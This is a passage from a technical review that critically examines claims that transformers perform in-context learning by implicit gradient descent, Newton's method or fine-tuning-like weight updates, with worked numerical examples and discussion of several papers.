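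Akyürek and colleagues used a similar set-up with eight-dimensional inputs and a 16-layer transformer. For almost any number of demonstrations, the normalised squared difference between the model's predictions and those of least squares was below 0.01. The model's predictions were much further from those of nearest neighbours, one step of gradient descent, and gradient descent that passes once through the demonstrations one at a time. With fewer than eight demonstrations, many weight vectors fit the data perfectly, and the model's predictions followed the shortest one, which is the standard least-squares solution.

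When Akyürek and colleagues added noise to the labels, ridge regression became the best match for the transformer's predictions. The best-fitting penalty was σ²/τ², where σ² is the variance of the noise and τ² is the variance of the true weights. A Bayesian who knew how the researchers generated the problems would choose the same penalty.

Smaller models behaved differently:

| Depth of the transformer | Closest standard method, without noise |
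|---|---|
| 1 layer | One gradient step, though the fit was poor in absolute terms |
| 2 to 4 layers | Ridge regression |
| 8 layers or more | Least squares |

A similar shift occurred as the researchers widened the hidden vectors. The table shows that the deep models' answers match least squares, but not whether models switch to a closed formula once they have the capacity or take many steps of gradient descent. The comparison included only one step of full gradient descent, and many steps from zero also converge to a least-squares solution. When there are several such solutions, they converge to the shortest one, because every update is a combination of the demonstrated inputs.

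To study how a trained model reaches its predictions, Akyürek and colleagues froze it and trained small networks, called probes, to read two quantities from its hidden states on a four-dimensional problem. The sum Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, which both gradient descent and ridge regression need, became readable at about layer 7, and the least-squares weight vector at about layer 12. Probes did much worse on a control model that didn't need to learn from the prompt because it was trained with a single fixed rule. A nonlinear probe beat a linear one, so the model stores these quantities less plainly than the hand-built constructions do. The order in which the quantities appear is consistent with both gradient descent and ridge regression, and probing doesn't show whether later layers use them.

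### Counting steps per layer

Algorithms that reach the same answer can still differ in how fast they converge. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared these speeds layer by layer in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* and argued that the trained models are not running gradient descent.

Gradient descent is a first-order method: it uses the slope of the loss. Second-order methods also use the curvature. The one that Fu and colleagues concentrate on, iterative Newton, approximates the inverse of S = Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ (the matrix XXᵀ above) without ever dividing. It starts from a rough guess M and repeats

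M ← 2M − MSM

and its weight vector at any stage is M Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. In one dimension, let S be 4 and the first guess 0.1, where the true inverse is 0.25. The relative error 1 − SM is 0.6, and each iteration squares it. Gradient descent with a matching learning rate only multiplies the error by 0.6 each time.

| Newton iterations | Error left | Gradient steps that leave the same error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
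| 1 | 0.36 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.017 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.0003 | 16 |

Gradient descent generally needs a number of steps proportional to κ log(1/ε) to reach an error of ε, where κ is the condition number. Iterative Newton needs about log κ + log log(1/ε) steps.

The table also shows why a single layer's outputs are not enough to distinguish Newton's method from gradient descent. Gradient descent reaches every Newton prediction in the table after more steps, so the two differ only in how fast their predictions progress from layer to layer.

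Fu and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers with softmax attention, and separate tokens for inputs and labels, on 20-dimensional regression problems with up to 40 demonstrations. They then froze each model and retrained only the final readout for every layer. For each layer, they found how many steps of Newton's method, and how many of gradient descent, produced the errors most similar to that layer's. Between layers 3 and 9, each layer advanced by roughly three Newton iterations. The matching number of gradient descent steps grew exponentially, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. By the last layers, both the model and Newton's method had reached the least-squares solution.

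In a second test, Fu and colleagues used badly conditioned problems, in which half of the directions had 100 times the variance of the others. They rotated the directions at random for every prompt so that no fixed preconditioner could correct for the difference. The transformer still matched about 21 Newton iterations, as it had on the easier problems, while gradient descent needed around 2,000 steps to do the same. The transformer's twelve layers therefore could not each have been taking one plain gradient step.

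This is strong evidence against plain gradient descent in these models, but weaker evidence for Newton's method, because BFGS, another method that uses curvature, matched the layers' progress just as well. Fu and colleagues claim only that the model approximates some second-order method. They also prove that a transformer can carry out k Newton iterations in k + 8 layers. A 12-layer model could do only four iterations this way, but the trained model matched 21, so it can't be using their construction. Other results about what transformers can compute come from *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which shows that two layers of linear attention are enough for one Newton iteration of matrix inversion and extends second-order constructions to logistic regression.

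GD++ is hard to classify as either a first-order or a second-order method. After k plain gradient steps, the weights depend on powers of S up to about k, while k Newton iterations reach powers of about 2ᵏ. One GD++ transformation turns λ into a cubic expression and a second turns that into one of degree nine, so the degree also grows exponentially with depth. Vladymyrov and colleagues later found that a variant of gradient descent can imitate iterative Newton by approximating the inverse implicitly. Fu and colleagues cite this as support for the second-order view, but it could equally support calling the method gradient descent with good preconditioning, and it is not clear that the two descriptions differ in more than name.

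### Predicting every element of a sequence

Language models learn by predicting the next token at every position, from text that nobody has divided into demonstrations and queries. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, moved closer to this setting. Their sequences are vectors in which each element is a fixed linear function of the one before, plus noise, and every sequence gets a new function W. Consecutive elements now play the part of input and label. To predict what follows sₜ, a model can fit a matrix Φ to the pairs it has seen,

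Lₜ(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖sᵢ₊₁ − Φsᵢ‖², summed over i < t

and then output Φsₜ. It has a separate regression problem of this kind at every position.

The model must solve them all under a causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. The mask does not affect a single layer's result, because position t needs only the pairs before it, but stacked layers no longer carry out gradient descent correctly. Take the earlier example, with demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a factor η/N of 0.1. Without a mask, the first layer lowers the labels to 1 and 2, the errors of a model with weight 1. With a mask, the first demonstration attends only to itself, and its label falls only to 1.8. The second layer then adds up errors from two different inner models.

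| Layers | Prediction without a mask | Prediction with a causal mask |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.74 |
| 4 | 5.63 | 6.28 |
| 8 | 5.98 | 6.73 |
| 20 | 6.00 | 6.24 |

The masked version overshoots the right answer, 6, and returns to it slowly, at the pace of the position with access to the least data. Von Oswald and colleagues call the stacked procedure biased and expect it to be slower than ordinary gradient descent.

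A mask doesn't force a model to learn from one example at a time, though. Online gradient descent does learn this way, updating its weights on only the newest example at each step. Fu and colleagues found that LSTMs trained on their regression problems behaved somewhat like this, with smaller errors on recent examples than on early ones. Their transformers did not show the same forgetting. Fu and colleagues suggest that this is a difference in memory, since an attention head can access every earlier example.

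The remedy of von Oswald and colleagues is to leave the errors alone until the end. Each position first uses several layers to transform its own current input into

(Σᵢ sᵢsᵢᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹ sₜ

where the sum runs over the earlier inputs and 1/λ, unrelated to the eigenvalues above, is the strength of a ridge penalty. The layers approach this vector by successive corrections, each of which needs only products that linear attention can compute. The original inputs stay available throughout, so no position depends on another position's half-finished work. A single gradient step then gives the ridge solution. In the small example, without a penalty, the sum of squared inputs is 1 + 4 = 5, and the query 3 becomes 0.6. The products of inputs and labels add up to 2 + 8 = 10, and 10 × 0.6 = 6, the right answer in one step.

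### Whether trained sequence models use the remedy

With one linear layer and tokens that already contained consecutive pairs, training led almost exactly to one gradient step from learned starting weights. With six layers, the trained weights were so structured that 16 numbers per head could replace 3,200, and averaging this compressed version with the original barely hurt performance. This succeeded where the five-layer regression experiment failed, but von Oswald and colleagues find the resulting compressed formula hard to interpret as a known algorithm. To connect it with their remedy, they probed the layers and found that deeper ones held both better predictions of the next element and better approximations of the transformed input.

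Von Oswald and colleagues then trained ordinary transformers, with softmax attention, MLPs and LayerNorm, on sequences in which each element was a separate token. The first attention layer learned to attend to the current and previous positions, which combines two neighboring elements in one token, as the first half of an induction head does. The later attention layers worked almost linearly. The researchers replaced these layers one at a time with linear layers trained to imitate them, and the loss barely changed if the vectors had enough dimensions. Replacing the first layer raised the loss substantially. Models with three and seven layers improved with context length almost exactly as three and seven steps of the proposed procedure did, although the researchers had tuned the procedure for accuracy, without reference to the transformers.

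For linear sequences with noise, the evidence for the gradient-based account goes well beyond showing that a transformer could work this way. But for the deep models, most of the evidence consists of matching loss curves and successful probes. The replacement experiment shows that the later layers are close to linear, but many algorithms share that property.

Von Oswald and colleagues gave these models a few-shot prompt (x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, from a linear rule), a kind of input the models had never seen. The error rose briefly, then fell as the number of demonstrations grew. It rose because the first layer joined every neighbouring pair, including each label with the unrelated input after it. Tuning a separator token to place between demonstrations reduced the error. Large language models show a similar early rise, and joining unrelated pairs is a candidate cause.

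The word "mesa-optimizer" in the title comes from Hubinger and colleagues, who used it for an optimizer that arises inside a trained network, rather than the one that trains it. Here the outer optimizer adjusts the transformer's weights, and the inner one adjusts Φ, which exists only in the activations, to minimise the squared error of a regression on the current sequence. These experiments give no evidence that the transformer has preferences about the world outside the sequence, makes plans, or keeps an aim from one prompt to the next. In discussions of AI risk, the term usually raises the worry that a trained system may pursue an objective its designers did not intend. Evidence that a transformer fits a line to its context shows learned optimization, but it does not show that the transformer has goals in that sense.

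### When training arrives at a gradient step

Even with one layer, the result depends on the data. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analyses a single linear layer trained to predict sequences xₜ₊₁ = Wxₜ. Its W is simpler than the one in the experiments, because it only multiplies each coordinate by a complex number of absolute value one. The paper proves that, from a suitable diagonal starting point, gradient flow trains the layer to take one gradient step from zero if the first element of the sequence meets a condition on its moments. This condition holds if the element's coordinates are independent, with mean zero and finite moments.

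The learned step can still give poor predictions. If the first element comes from a normal distribution, then on long sequences the prediction averages one fifth of the correct value. The sizes of the coordinates never change along a sequence, so for coordinate j a gradient step returns the right answer multiplied by the learning rate times xⱼ². Training produces one learning rate for all sequences, and for long sequences this rate approaches E[x⁴]/E[x⁶]. For a normal distribution with variance σ², that is 3σ⁴/(15σ⁶) = 1/(5σ²). Since xⱼ² averages σ², the learning rate times xⱼ² averages 1/5. The step recovers the right answer if each sequence starts from a vector with a single nonzero entry of fixed size, because the same learning rate is then correct for every sequence.

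When the moment condition fails, training may not produce plain gradient descent. Zheng and colleagues prove that it doesn't if every sequence starts from a vector of ones. In their simulations, the weight matrices kept a strong diagonal but gained nonzero entries elsewhere, which looks more like a preconditioned gradient step. Real text satisfies none of these assumptions, so the theorem is most useful as a warning that next-token training does not lead to gradient descent by default, even in a model small enough to analyse completely.

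### Softmax and classification

The sequence models did best when their later layers did not use the softmax's nonlinearity, but the nonlinearity is useful in some tasks. *Softmax > Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) studies classification, which is closer to choosing a token than regression is. Each prompt has a few hidden class vectors on a sphere, and every point belongs to the class of the nearest vector. The prompt gives the model labelled points, and the model has to classify another.

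They first show that linear attention can take one gradient step on the usual classification loss, cross-entropy. From zero weights the inner model gives every class the same probability, and this constant drops out of the final prediction, so what remains is again a sum of labels weighted by xᵢ·x. Softmax attention replaces the dot product with its exponential. For vectors of length one,

‖xᵢ − x‖² = 2 − 2xᵢ·x

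so the exponential of the dot product is, up to a constant, a bell-shaped function of the distance between the two points. Weighting labels in this way amounts to a gradient step for a linear model on a very large set of features, which nobody has to write out. This is kernel gradient descent. The softmax also divides by the total weight, and Dragutinović and colleagues interpret this as a learning rate that adapts to the context and shrinks when many demonstrations lie near the query.

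Trained single-layer models with linear or softmax attention each behaved like the corresponding construction. Softmax attention did better on the harder problems, which the researchers attribute to both the shape of the kernel and the adaptive learning rate.

The adaptive rate makes the computation harder to describe as gradient descent. In gradient descent, the learning rate may depend on the demonstrations but not on the query, because the inner model is supposed to be trained before it receives a query. If the rate changes with each query, the demonstrations no longer determine a single trained model that could answer every query. Kernel smoothing describes the same computation without this problem.

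## Rewriting the effect of a prompt as a change in weights

The regression constructions need a transformer with particular weights, and Shen and colleagues object that actual language models don't have them. Two other derivations start from attention layers with whatever weights training has produced. Both rewrite the effect of the context as a change to a weight matrix, which seems to extend the gradient descent account to models trained on text. But the formulas hold for any set of weights, including those of models that learn nothing from their prompts.

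### Attention as a sum of weight updates

When gradient descent trains a linear layer, each training example changes the weight matrix by a column vector times a row vector, called an outer product. The row is the layer's input xᵢ. The column is an error signal eᵢ, the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, multiplied by minus the learning rate. After training, the layer's output for a new input x is

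Wx = (W₀ + Σᵢ eᵢxᵢᵀ)x = W₀x + Σᵢ eᵢ(xᵢ·x)

The last sum is linear self-attention, with the training inputs as keys, the error signals as values and the new input as the query. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, call this the dual form of the layer and trace the mathematics to work by Aizerman and colleagues in 1964. They used it to study ordinary trained networks, because the dot products xᵢ·x show which training examples a prediction draws on.

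Irie and colleagues prove the general proposition that any matrix of the form Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ acts on an input exactly as linear attention with keys kᵢ and values vᵢ does. This doesn't involve gradient descent unless the values are error signals, which requires a loss.

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, apply the result in the opposite direction, from attention to weight updates. They remove the softmax and a scaling factor from an attention head and separate the demonstration tokens from the tokens of the query. If x′ᵢ is the hidden state of a demonstration token and X holds the hidden states of the query's own earlier tokens, the head's output for a query vector q becomes

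W_V X(W_K X)ᵀq + Σᵢ W_V x′ᵢ(W_K x′ᵢ)ᵀq = (W_ZSL + ΔW_ICL)q

W_ZSL is the matrix the head would apply without demonstrations (ZSL is short for zero-shot learning), and ΔW_ICL is what the demonstrations add to it.

| Linear layer trained by gradient descent | Attention over demonstrations |
|---|---|
| Starting weights W₀ | W_ZSL |
| Training input xᵢ | Key W_K x′ᵢ |
| Error signal eᵢ | Value W_V x′ᵢ |
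| New input x | Query vector q |

Dai and colleagues call the values "meta-gradients" and conclude that it is reasonable to understand ICL as implicit fine-tuning. But they match values to error signals only by analogy. An error signal depends on a loss and points in the direction that reduces it, while a value is a fixed linear function of a token's hidden state. They don't specify a loss that has these values as its gradients. By contrast, in von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the value matrix computes W₀x − y, the error of a squared loss.

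In the earlier example with demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4), the labels 2 and 4 served as values and gave a weight change of 1. With the same keys, 1 and 2, and the same factor of 0.1, values of 7 and −3 give a weight change of 0.1 × (7 − 6) = 0.1. This is also a sum of outer products, but it is unrelated to the squared error on the demonstrations.

W_ZSL is also a questionable starting point in deeper layers. The query's tokens have already attended to the demonstrations in earlier layers, so X and q differ from what they would be without demonstrations. The zero-shot matrix is fully separate from the demonstrations' update only in the first layer.

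In *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens*, Ren and Liu (2023) call the comparison "more of a formal resemblance" and supply a loss, without dropping the softmax. They write the exponential of a dot product as a dot product of feature vectors, φ(k)·φ(q). For an inner model Wφ(x), the loss is

L(W) = −(1/ηD) Σᵢ (W_V xᵢ)ᵀ W φ(W_K xᵢ)

One gradient step with learning rate η adds (1/D) Σᵢ W_V xᵢ φ(W_K xᵢ)ᵀ to W, which is the demonstrations' contribution to softmax attention. But the loss is a strange one for learning a task, because its targets are the transformer's own projections of the demonstration tokens, which need not be the answers the demonstrations give. The loss is also linear in W, so its gradient is constant, every step makes the same update, and it has no minimum. Ren and Liu treat D as a constant, but to reproduce the softmax,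 D has to be the sum of the exponentiated scores, which changes with the query.

The derivation therefore gives little support to implicit fine-tuning as an account of learning. Dai and colleagues provide better evidence in their experiments comparing prompting with fine-tuning, which the next section examines.

### An exact identity for a transformer block

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, keep the softmax and include the MLP. Let a be the attention layer's output at the query position without the context, and let a_C be its output with the context. The MLP begins by multiplying this vector by a matrix W. They look for a change ΔW that makes the MLP compute from a what it would normally compute from a_C:

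(W + ΔW)a = Wa_C, or ΔW a = W(a_C − a)

Since aᵀa = ‖a‖², one solution is

ΔW = W(a_C − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

The rest of the MLP then receives exactly the same numbers as before, so the block's output is the same. The only condition is that a is not zero. ΔW is a column times a row, so it has rank one.

Suppose W is the identity matrix and the context changes the attention output from (1, 0) to (1, 1). The difference is (0, 1), and ‖a‖² is 1. Multiplying the column (0, 1) by the row (1, 0) gives, with rows separated by semicolons,

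ΔW = [0 0; 1 0] and W + ΔW = [1 0; 1 1]

The changed matrix turns (1, 0) into (1, 1), as required. It leaves (0, 1) unchanged, and in general the update has no effect on inputs at right angles to a.

Many other matrices also work. In this example, [0 p; 1 r] works for any numbers p and r, because the input (1, 0) multiplies the second column by zero. Dherin and colleagues prove that their formula gives the solution with the smallest sum of squared entries. This criterion makes the solution unique, but they chose it, and nothing in the forward pass determines which solution is the right one.

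A skip connection also carries the attention output past the MLP into the residual stream, where a change to W can't affect it. In the example, the weight change would make the MLP behave as if it had received (1, 1), but the skip connection would still carry (1, 0). Dherin and colleagues therefore add the missing a_C − a = (0, 1) to the bias at the end of the MLP. With a weight change and a bias change in every block, their theorem covers a whole stack of blocks.

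The bias change is a vector added to the residual stream, and they compare it to the vectors of Hendel and colleagues and Todd and colleagues. The likeness is limited because the bias change is specific to one context and one query and includes the context's whole effect on the attention output, whereas a function vector is an average over many prompts that still works on new queries. The identity doesn't explain why such an average should work.

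Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, pointed out that an earlier version of their treatment of the skip connection left the token's own vector x out of the MLP's input. The current version fixes this by including x in the output of the attention layer. It still describes its block as Pre-LN, the arrangement in most large language models, where LayerNorm comes before the attention and before the MLP, but its formula normalises after each addition, as the original 2017 transformer did. In a Pre-LN block, the MLP receives a normalised vector while the bypass carries the unnormalised one, so the weight change has to correct for the difference in the normalised vector and the bias change for the difference in the unnormalised one.

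### Other positions, later blocks and normalisation

Innocenti and Achour cover the Pre-LN case by treating the two routes separately. Let f be the full input to the MLP when the block receives the query alone, and gᵢ the full input at position i when it receives the whole prompt. Let s and sᵢ be the corresponding vectors on the bypass. The changes are

ΔWᵢ = W(gᵢ − f)fᵀ / ‖f‖² and Δbᵢ = sᵢ − s

As before, we can check this by multiplying ΔWᵢ by f, which gives W(gᵢ − f). LayerNorm doesn't affect the check, because f and gᵢ are the vectors after normalisation. The same formula applies to later blocks, whose inputs are the context and query as transformed by the previous blocks.

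The extension to every position shows how little the algebra requires. The starting vector f always comes from the query, even when i is an earlier position. In the antonym prompt, the last token is an arrow, so the theorem gives a change in weights and bias that makes the block, given only that arrow, output the vector it normally produces at "cold". Much of this change has to make up for the difference between an arrow and the word "cold", and it would be odd to call that part learning from the demonstrations.

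Innocenti and Achour confirmed the formula on five-block transformers trained on linear regression with two-dimensional inputs. They then measured the alignment between weight updates by treating each update as a vector and taking the cosine of the angle between pairs of them. For a given prompt, the pattern of alignment between updates at different positions looked qualitatively similar from block to block. But the alignment between the last token's updates in different blocks showed no particular structure at any point in training.

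All the updates within one block share the row fᵀ, so their alignment depends only on the columns W(gᵢ − f). The consistent pattern between positions means that tokens which the context pushes in similar directions in one block tend to be pushed in similar directions in the next. The lack of alignment between blocks does not support the idea that successive blocks continue a single descent, but it is only weak evidence against it, because the hidden units of different MLPs have no natural correspondence. Innocenti and Achour note that their work is limited to one step of token generation, and they suggest analysing models trained on language.

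Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, extended the method to language models. Models such as Google's Gemma have no bias at the end of the MLP, so the method instead changes a vector that scales the MLP's output. If an entry of that output is 2 and the bypass is missing 0.5, raising the entry's scale by 0.25 adds the missing 0.5. This fails only when the entry is zero. In tests on Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion weights, they found near-perfect agreement between the original model with its prompt and the changed model without it.

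The main prompt in that test asked for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. It contained no demonstrations or input-output rule to learn. Goldwaser and colleagues also recomputed the changes for every new token, so each set of changes reproduced the effect of the tokens generated so far as well as the prompt. The result confirms that the equivalence holds in a real model, but it does not show how the model learns a task from examples.

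### When the update is a gradient step

Dherin and colleagues also read the updates as a process. If the context arrives one token at a time, each longer context has its own implicit weight update, which gives a sequence of matrices W₀, W₁, W₂ and so on. They prove that every step in the sequence has the form of gradient descent,

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ − h∇Lᵢ(Wᵢ)

with h = 1/‖a‖² and a different loss Lᵢ for each token. The loss is linear in the weights, and its gradient measures how much the new token changes the attention output.

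Any sequence can be written as gradient descent if the loss can change at each step. Take the numbers 5, 2 and 11, with a step size h of 1. The loss 3w has gradient 3 and takes 5 to 2, and the loss −9w has gradient −9 and takes 2 to 11. Both losses were chosen after the fact to fit the sequence. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge this in a remark, calling the gradient form "an algebraic consequence of the additive structure of the weight updates". They say the content of the result lies in the particular gradient and in cases where it matches a loss for the task.

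They work out one such case. Each demonstration is a single token (xᵢ, yᵢ), the query is (x, 0), and the attention is linear. They choose the attention weights so that the values are the tokens themselves and the score of demonstration i is −η(xᵢ·x). In place of an MLP there is one linear layer, W = [ω₀, −1], which computes ω₀x − y from a vector (x, y). The attention output is then

a_C = (x, 0) − η Σᵢ (xᵢ·x)(xᵢ, yᵢ)

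and multiplying by W gives

ω₀x − η Σᵢ (ω₀xᵢ − yᵢ)(xᵢ·x)

This is the prediction of a linear model after one step of gradient descent from ω₀ on the summed squared error ½ Σᵢ (ω₀xᵢ − yᵢ)². The step is full-batch (it uses all the demonstrations at once) because the attention layer computes every error from the same starting weights.

With the query 3, ω₀ = 0 and η = 0.1, adding the demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4) changes the attention output from (3, 0) to (1.5, −3). The linear layer [0, −1] maps (1.5, −3) to 3. The rank-one formula gives ΔW = [1, 0], so the changed layer is [1, −1], which maps (3, 0) to 3 as well. The 1 in ΔW is the weight change that gradient descent produced in the earlier worked example.

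With more than one input dimension, the two updates can differ. Suppose the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have the label 2, ω₀ is zero and η is 0.5. The gradient step changes the weights on the inputs by (1, 1). The rank-one formula gives (1, 0) for the query (1, 0) and (0, 1) for the query (0, 1). Each is the component of the gradient step along the query. The full step (1, 1) produces the right output for every query, so in this setting a single change of weights represents the effect of the demonstrations.

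Dherin and colleagues present the case as an existence proof, but von Oswald and colleagues' construction had already supplied one. Both use the same algorithm, except that Dherin and colleagues compute the error in the linear layer after the attention instead of in the value matrix.

They also compared the implicit updates with actual fine-tuning in a one-layer transformer trained on two-dimensional regression. They calculated the implicit update to the MLP's weights as the number of examples grew, and separately trained those weights on the same examples, one at a time. The loss fell similarly in both cases, and the two kinds of update were highly aligned, which the identity alone does not guarantee. But they did not test any alternative to gradient descent, and transformers trained on regression were already the most favourable case for the account.

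### From an equivalent update to an explanation of learning

The identity holds even if the context is irrelevant, misleading or random, and even if the transformer's weights are random. If an unrelated sentence moves the attention output from (1, 0) to (1, 1), the implicit weight update is [0 0; 1 0], the same as if useful demonstrations had moved the output that way. Dherin and colleagues state that the dynamics are valid for any prompt and any weights, including those before training, and that at this level of generality there may be no task or meaningful learning to compare them with.

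Their definition of "implicit" limits the claim further. Other work traces the explicit computation of a forward pass, whereas they describe a different computation with the same output, "one in which a weight update replaces the prompt context". The hardware never performs this second computation. Calculating the weight update also requires the attention output computed with the context present, so the formula takes the effect that needs explaining as an input.

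The theorem also covers recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step without attention. When Dherin and colleagues replaced the attention layer with a recurrent one, the implicit updates did not stabilize as the context grew, whereas the attention model's updates steadily shrank. They take this to explain why recurrent networks are worse at ICL, but it may largely restate the difference, because if additional examples stop changing the attention output, the updates calculated from that output must stop changing too. Either way, the difference between good and bad in-context learners lies in how the contextual layer responds to examples, and the identity does not explain that response.

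Another obstacle is that the weight change depends on the query, as the adaptive learning rate of softmax attention did. In the small example with W equal to the identity, suppose a second query has the attention output (0, 1) without the context and (1, 1) with it. The first query's update leaves (0, 1) unchanged, so it fails for the second query. The only change that works for both is adding [0 1; 1 0] to W, which turns a third query's output of (1, 1) into (2, 2). If the context actually produces (1, 2), no fixed change to W works for all three.

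Dherin and colleagues say that a single fixed update probably can't represent a context exactly in a general transformer block. They approximate one by calculating the updates for a set of calibration queries and finding the matrix that fits them best. In a one-layer model trained on regression, the gap between calibration queries and new ones narrowed consistently as the calibration set grew to 100. This is closer to ordinary learning, since one weight change works for queries that weren't used to calculate it. A test on language models should therefore look for a fixed update, derived from the demonstrations, that handles new queries of the same task and fails when the demonstrations are wrong or irrelevant.

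Such a test would still not identify the algorithm. That requires a loss defined on the demonstrations in advance, evidence that the update reduces this loss, and a comparison with other procedures that would also reduce it. A mechanistic account must also explain how the heads compute the update and include an intervention that disrupts it. Goldwaser and colleagues note that infinitely many updates give the same output and that, in theory, changes to the final layer alone could reproduce the effect of the whole context. The distribution of updates across layers is therefore not evidence of where learning takes place.

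*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) lists the implicit low-rank update, along with gradient descent and ridge regression, as a learning algorithm that the forward pass might execute. This classification is too generous, because gradient descent and ridge regression determine which update follows from a given set of demonstrations, while the identity fits whatever update the attention layer produces. The identity may be more immediately useful in practice. The same paper mentions In-Context Compilation, which uses a direct formula to write a context's shift in activations into the weights.

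### Scores in place of labels

A more recent derivation applies the approach to prompts that contain several attempts at one problem, each with a numerical score. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, compare the effect of such a prompt to REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm that makes each sampled output more or less likely in proportion to its reward. They construct a linear attention head whose score for attempt i is its reward rᵢ and whose value is the embedding yᵢ, the vector that represents the attempt. The head adds

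(η/N) Σᵢ rᵢyᵢ

to the hidden state. This equals the REINFORCE step on the hidden state only if the rewards average to zero and the output layer applies an identity matrix. Two attempts with scores of 61 and 78 show why the average matters. The raw scores pull the hidden state towards both attempts, and nearly as strongly towards the worse one. After subtracting the mean, the scores are −8.5 and 8.5, and the state moves away from the worse attempt. Kaneko and Baldwin describe the general relation as a structural analogy and don't claim that pretrained models use these weights.

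The experiments used raw scores and five open-weight language models. The prompt tended to raise an attempt's probability more when the attempt had a higher score, with rank correlations between 0.44 and 0.74. The attempts appeared in ascending order of score, so a bias towards recent text could have contributed, but the correlation was only 0.06 in a control without scores, which makes that less likely. Halving the output of the attention heads that best tracked the scores weakened the correlation by 31 to 42%, while halving random heads changed it by less than 5%.

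This is causal evidence that the models use the scores. The evidence for policy gradient in particular is weaker. Kaneko and Baldwin compared the probability changes from prompting with those from one REINFORCE step on the same eight attempts, and the cosine similarity exceeded 0.45 for every model and task. However, many procedures that favour high-scoring attempts would give a positive similarity, and a value around 0.5 leaves much of the change unexplained.

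## Comparing prompting with fine-tuning in pretrained models

Researchers can test whether a prompt changes a language model in the way that training on the same demonstrations would by giving one copy of the model the demonstrations in a prompt, fine-tuning a second copy on them, and comparing the two on the same queries. This test is more direct than an algebraic argument, which can't settle the question. Dai and colleagues used it to support their reading of attention as implicit fine-tuning.

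The gradient descent claim has two versions, and comparisons of prompting with fine-tuning bear on them differently. In the whole-model version, which Dai and colleagues defend, demonstrations affect the language model as fine-tuning its own weights would. In the inner-model version, which comes from the regression experiments, the forward pass trains a small model whose weights exist only in the activations. Most of the evidence in this section concerns the whole-model version.

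### Four measures of similarity

Dai and colleagues used two GPT-style models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, and six classification datasets. The models had to judge how positive a sentence or review is (SST2, SST5 and MR), whether a sentence is subjective (Subj), what topic a news article covers (AGNews), and whether one statement follows from another (CB). Each prompt held up to 32 demonstrations. To keep the comparison close, they fine-tuned the models on the same demonstrations in the same order, taking one step on each and changing only the matrices that produce keys and values.

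One measure concerns the answers. Among the queries that a model got wrong without demonstrations but right after fine-tuning, Dai and colleagues counted the share that it also got right with a prompt. For the smaller model the results, in per cent, were:

| Dataset | Accuracy without demonstrations | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Accuracy with a prompt | Share of fine-tuning's corrections that prompting also made |
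|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 70.5 | 73.9 | 92.7 | 91.8 |
| SST5 | 39.3 | 39.5 | 45.0 | 66.7 |
| MR | 65.9 | 73.0 | 89.0 | 97.1 |
| Subj | 72.6 | 77.8 | 90.0 | 87.2 |
| AGNews | 46.3 | 65.3 | 79.2 | 83.1 |
| CB | 37.5 | 55.4 | 57.1 | 87.5 |

The share averaged 85.6% for this model and 89.4% for the larger one, and Dai and colleagues conclude that ICL covers most of the correct behaviour of fine-tuning. But prompting was usually much more accurate than fine-tuning, and a more accurate method will get right most of the queries that a weaker one does, however it works. On SST2 the smaller model answered 29.5% of queries wrongly without demonstrations and 7.3% with them. Prompting must therefore have corrected at least 75% of the original errors, whether or not fine-tuning corrected the same ones. The measure also ignores queries that only prompting got right. These made up at least 18.8% of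 all SST2 queries, a large disagreement for two procedures that are supposed to be equivalent.

The other three measures compare the models' internals, averaged over the six datasets:

| What they compared | 1.3 billion weights | 2.7 billion weights | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in attention output, prompted and fine-tuned (cosine) | 0.186 | 0.225 | About 0 for random changes |
| Attention scores on the query's own tokens, prompted and fine-tuned (cosine) | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 for the model before fine-tuning |
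| Ranking of the demonstration tokens by attention (rank correlation) | 0.193 | 0.214 | About 0 for random rankings |

All three are above their baselines, but none is high. A cosine of 0.186 corresponds to an angle of about 79 degrees between the two changes, where 90 would mean no relation. A rank correlation of 0.193 means the two rankings order about 60% of token pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance. The ranking for the fine-tuned model is also somewhat artificial, because that model has no demonstrations in its prompt to attend to. Dai and colleagues built a substitute from the dot products between the last token's query vector and the query vectors they had recorded for the training tokens.

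Dai and colleagues also tried to use the analogy to design a better model. Momentum, a standard addition to gradient descent, averages each gradient with earlier ones, so they added a running average of earlier value vectors to the output of attention. In models with 350 million weights, this raised average accuracy on six few-shot tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. The improvement is weak evidence for the analogy, because the running average favours recent tokens and, as they note, such a bias is known to help language models.

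### What an untrained model scores

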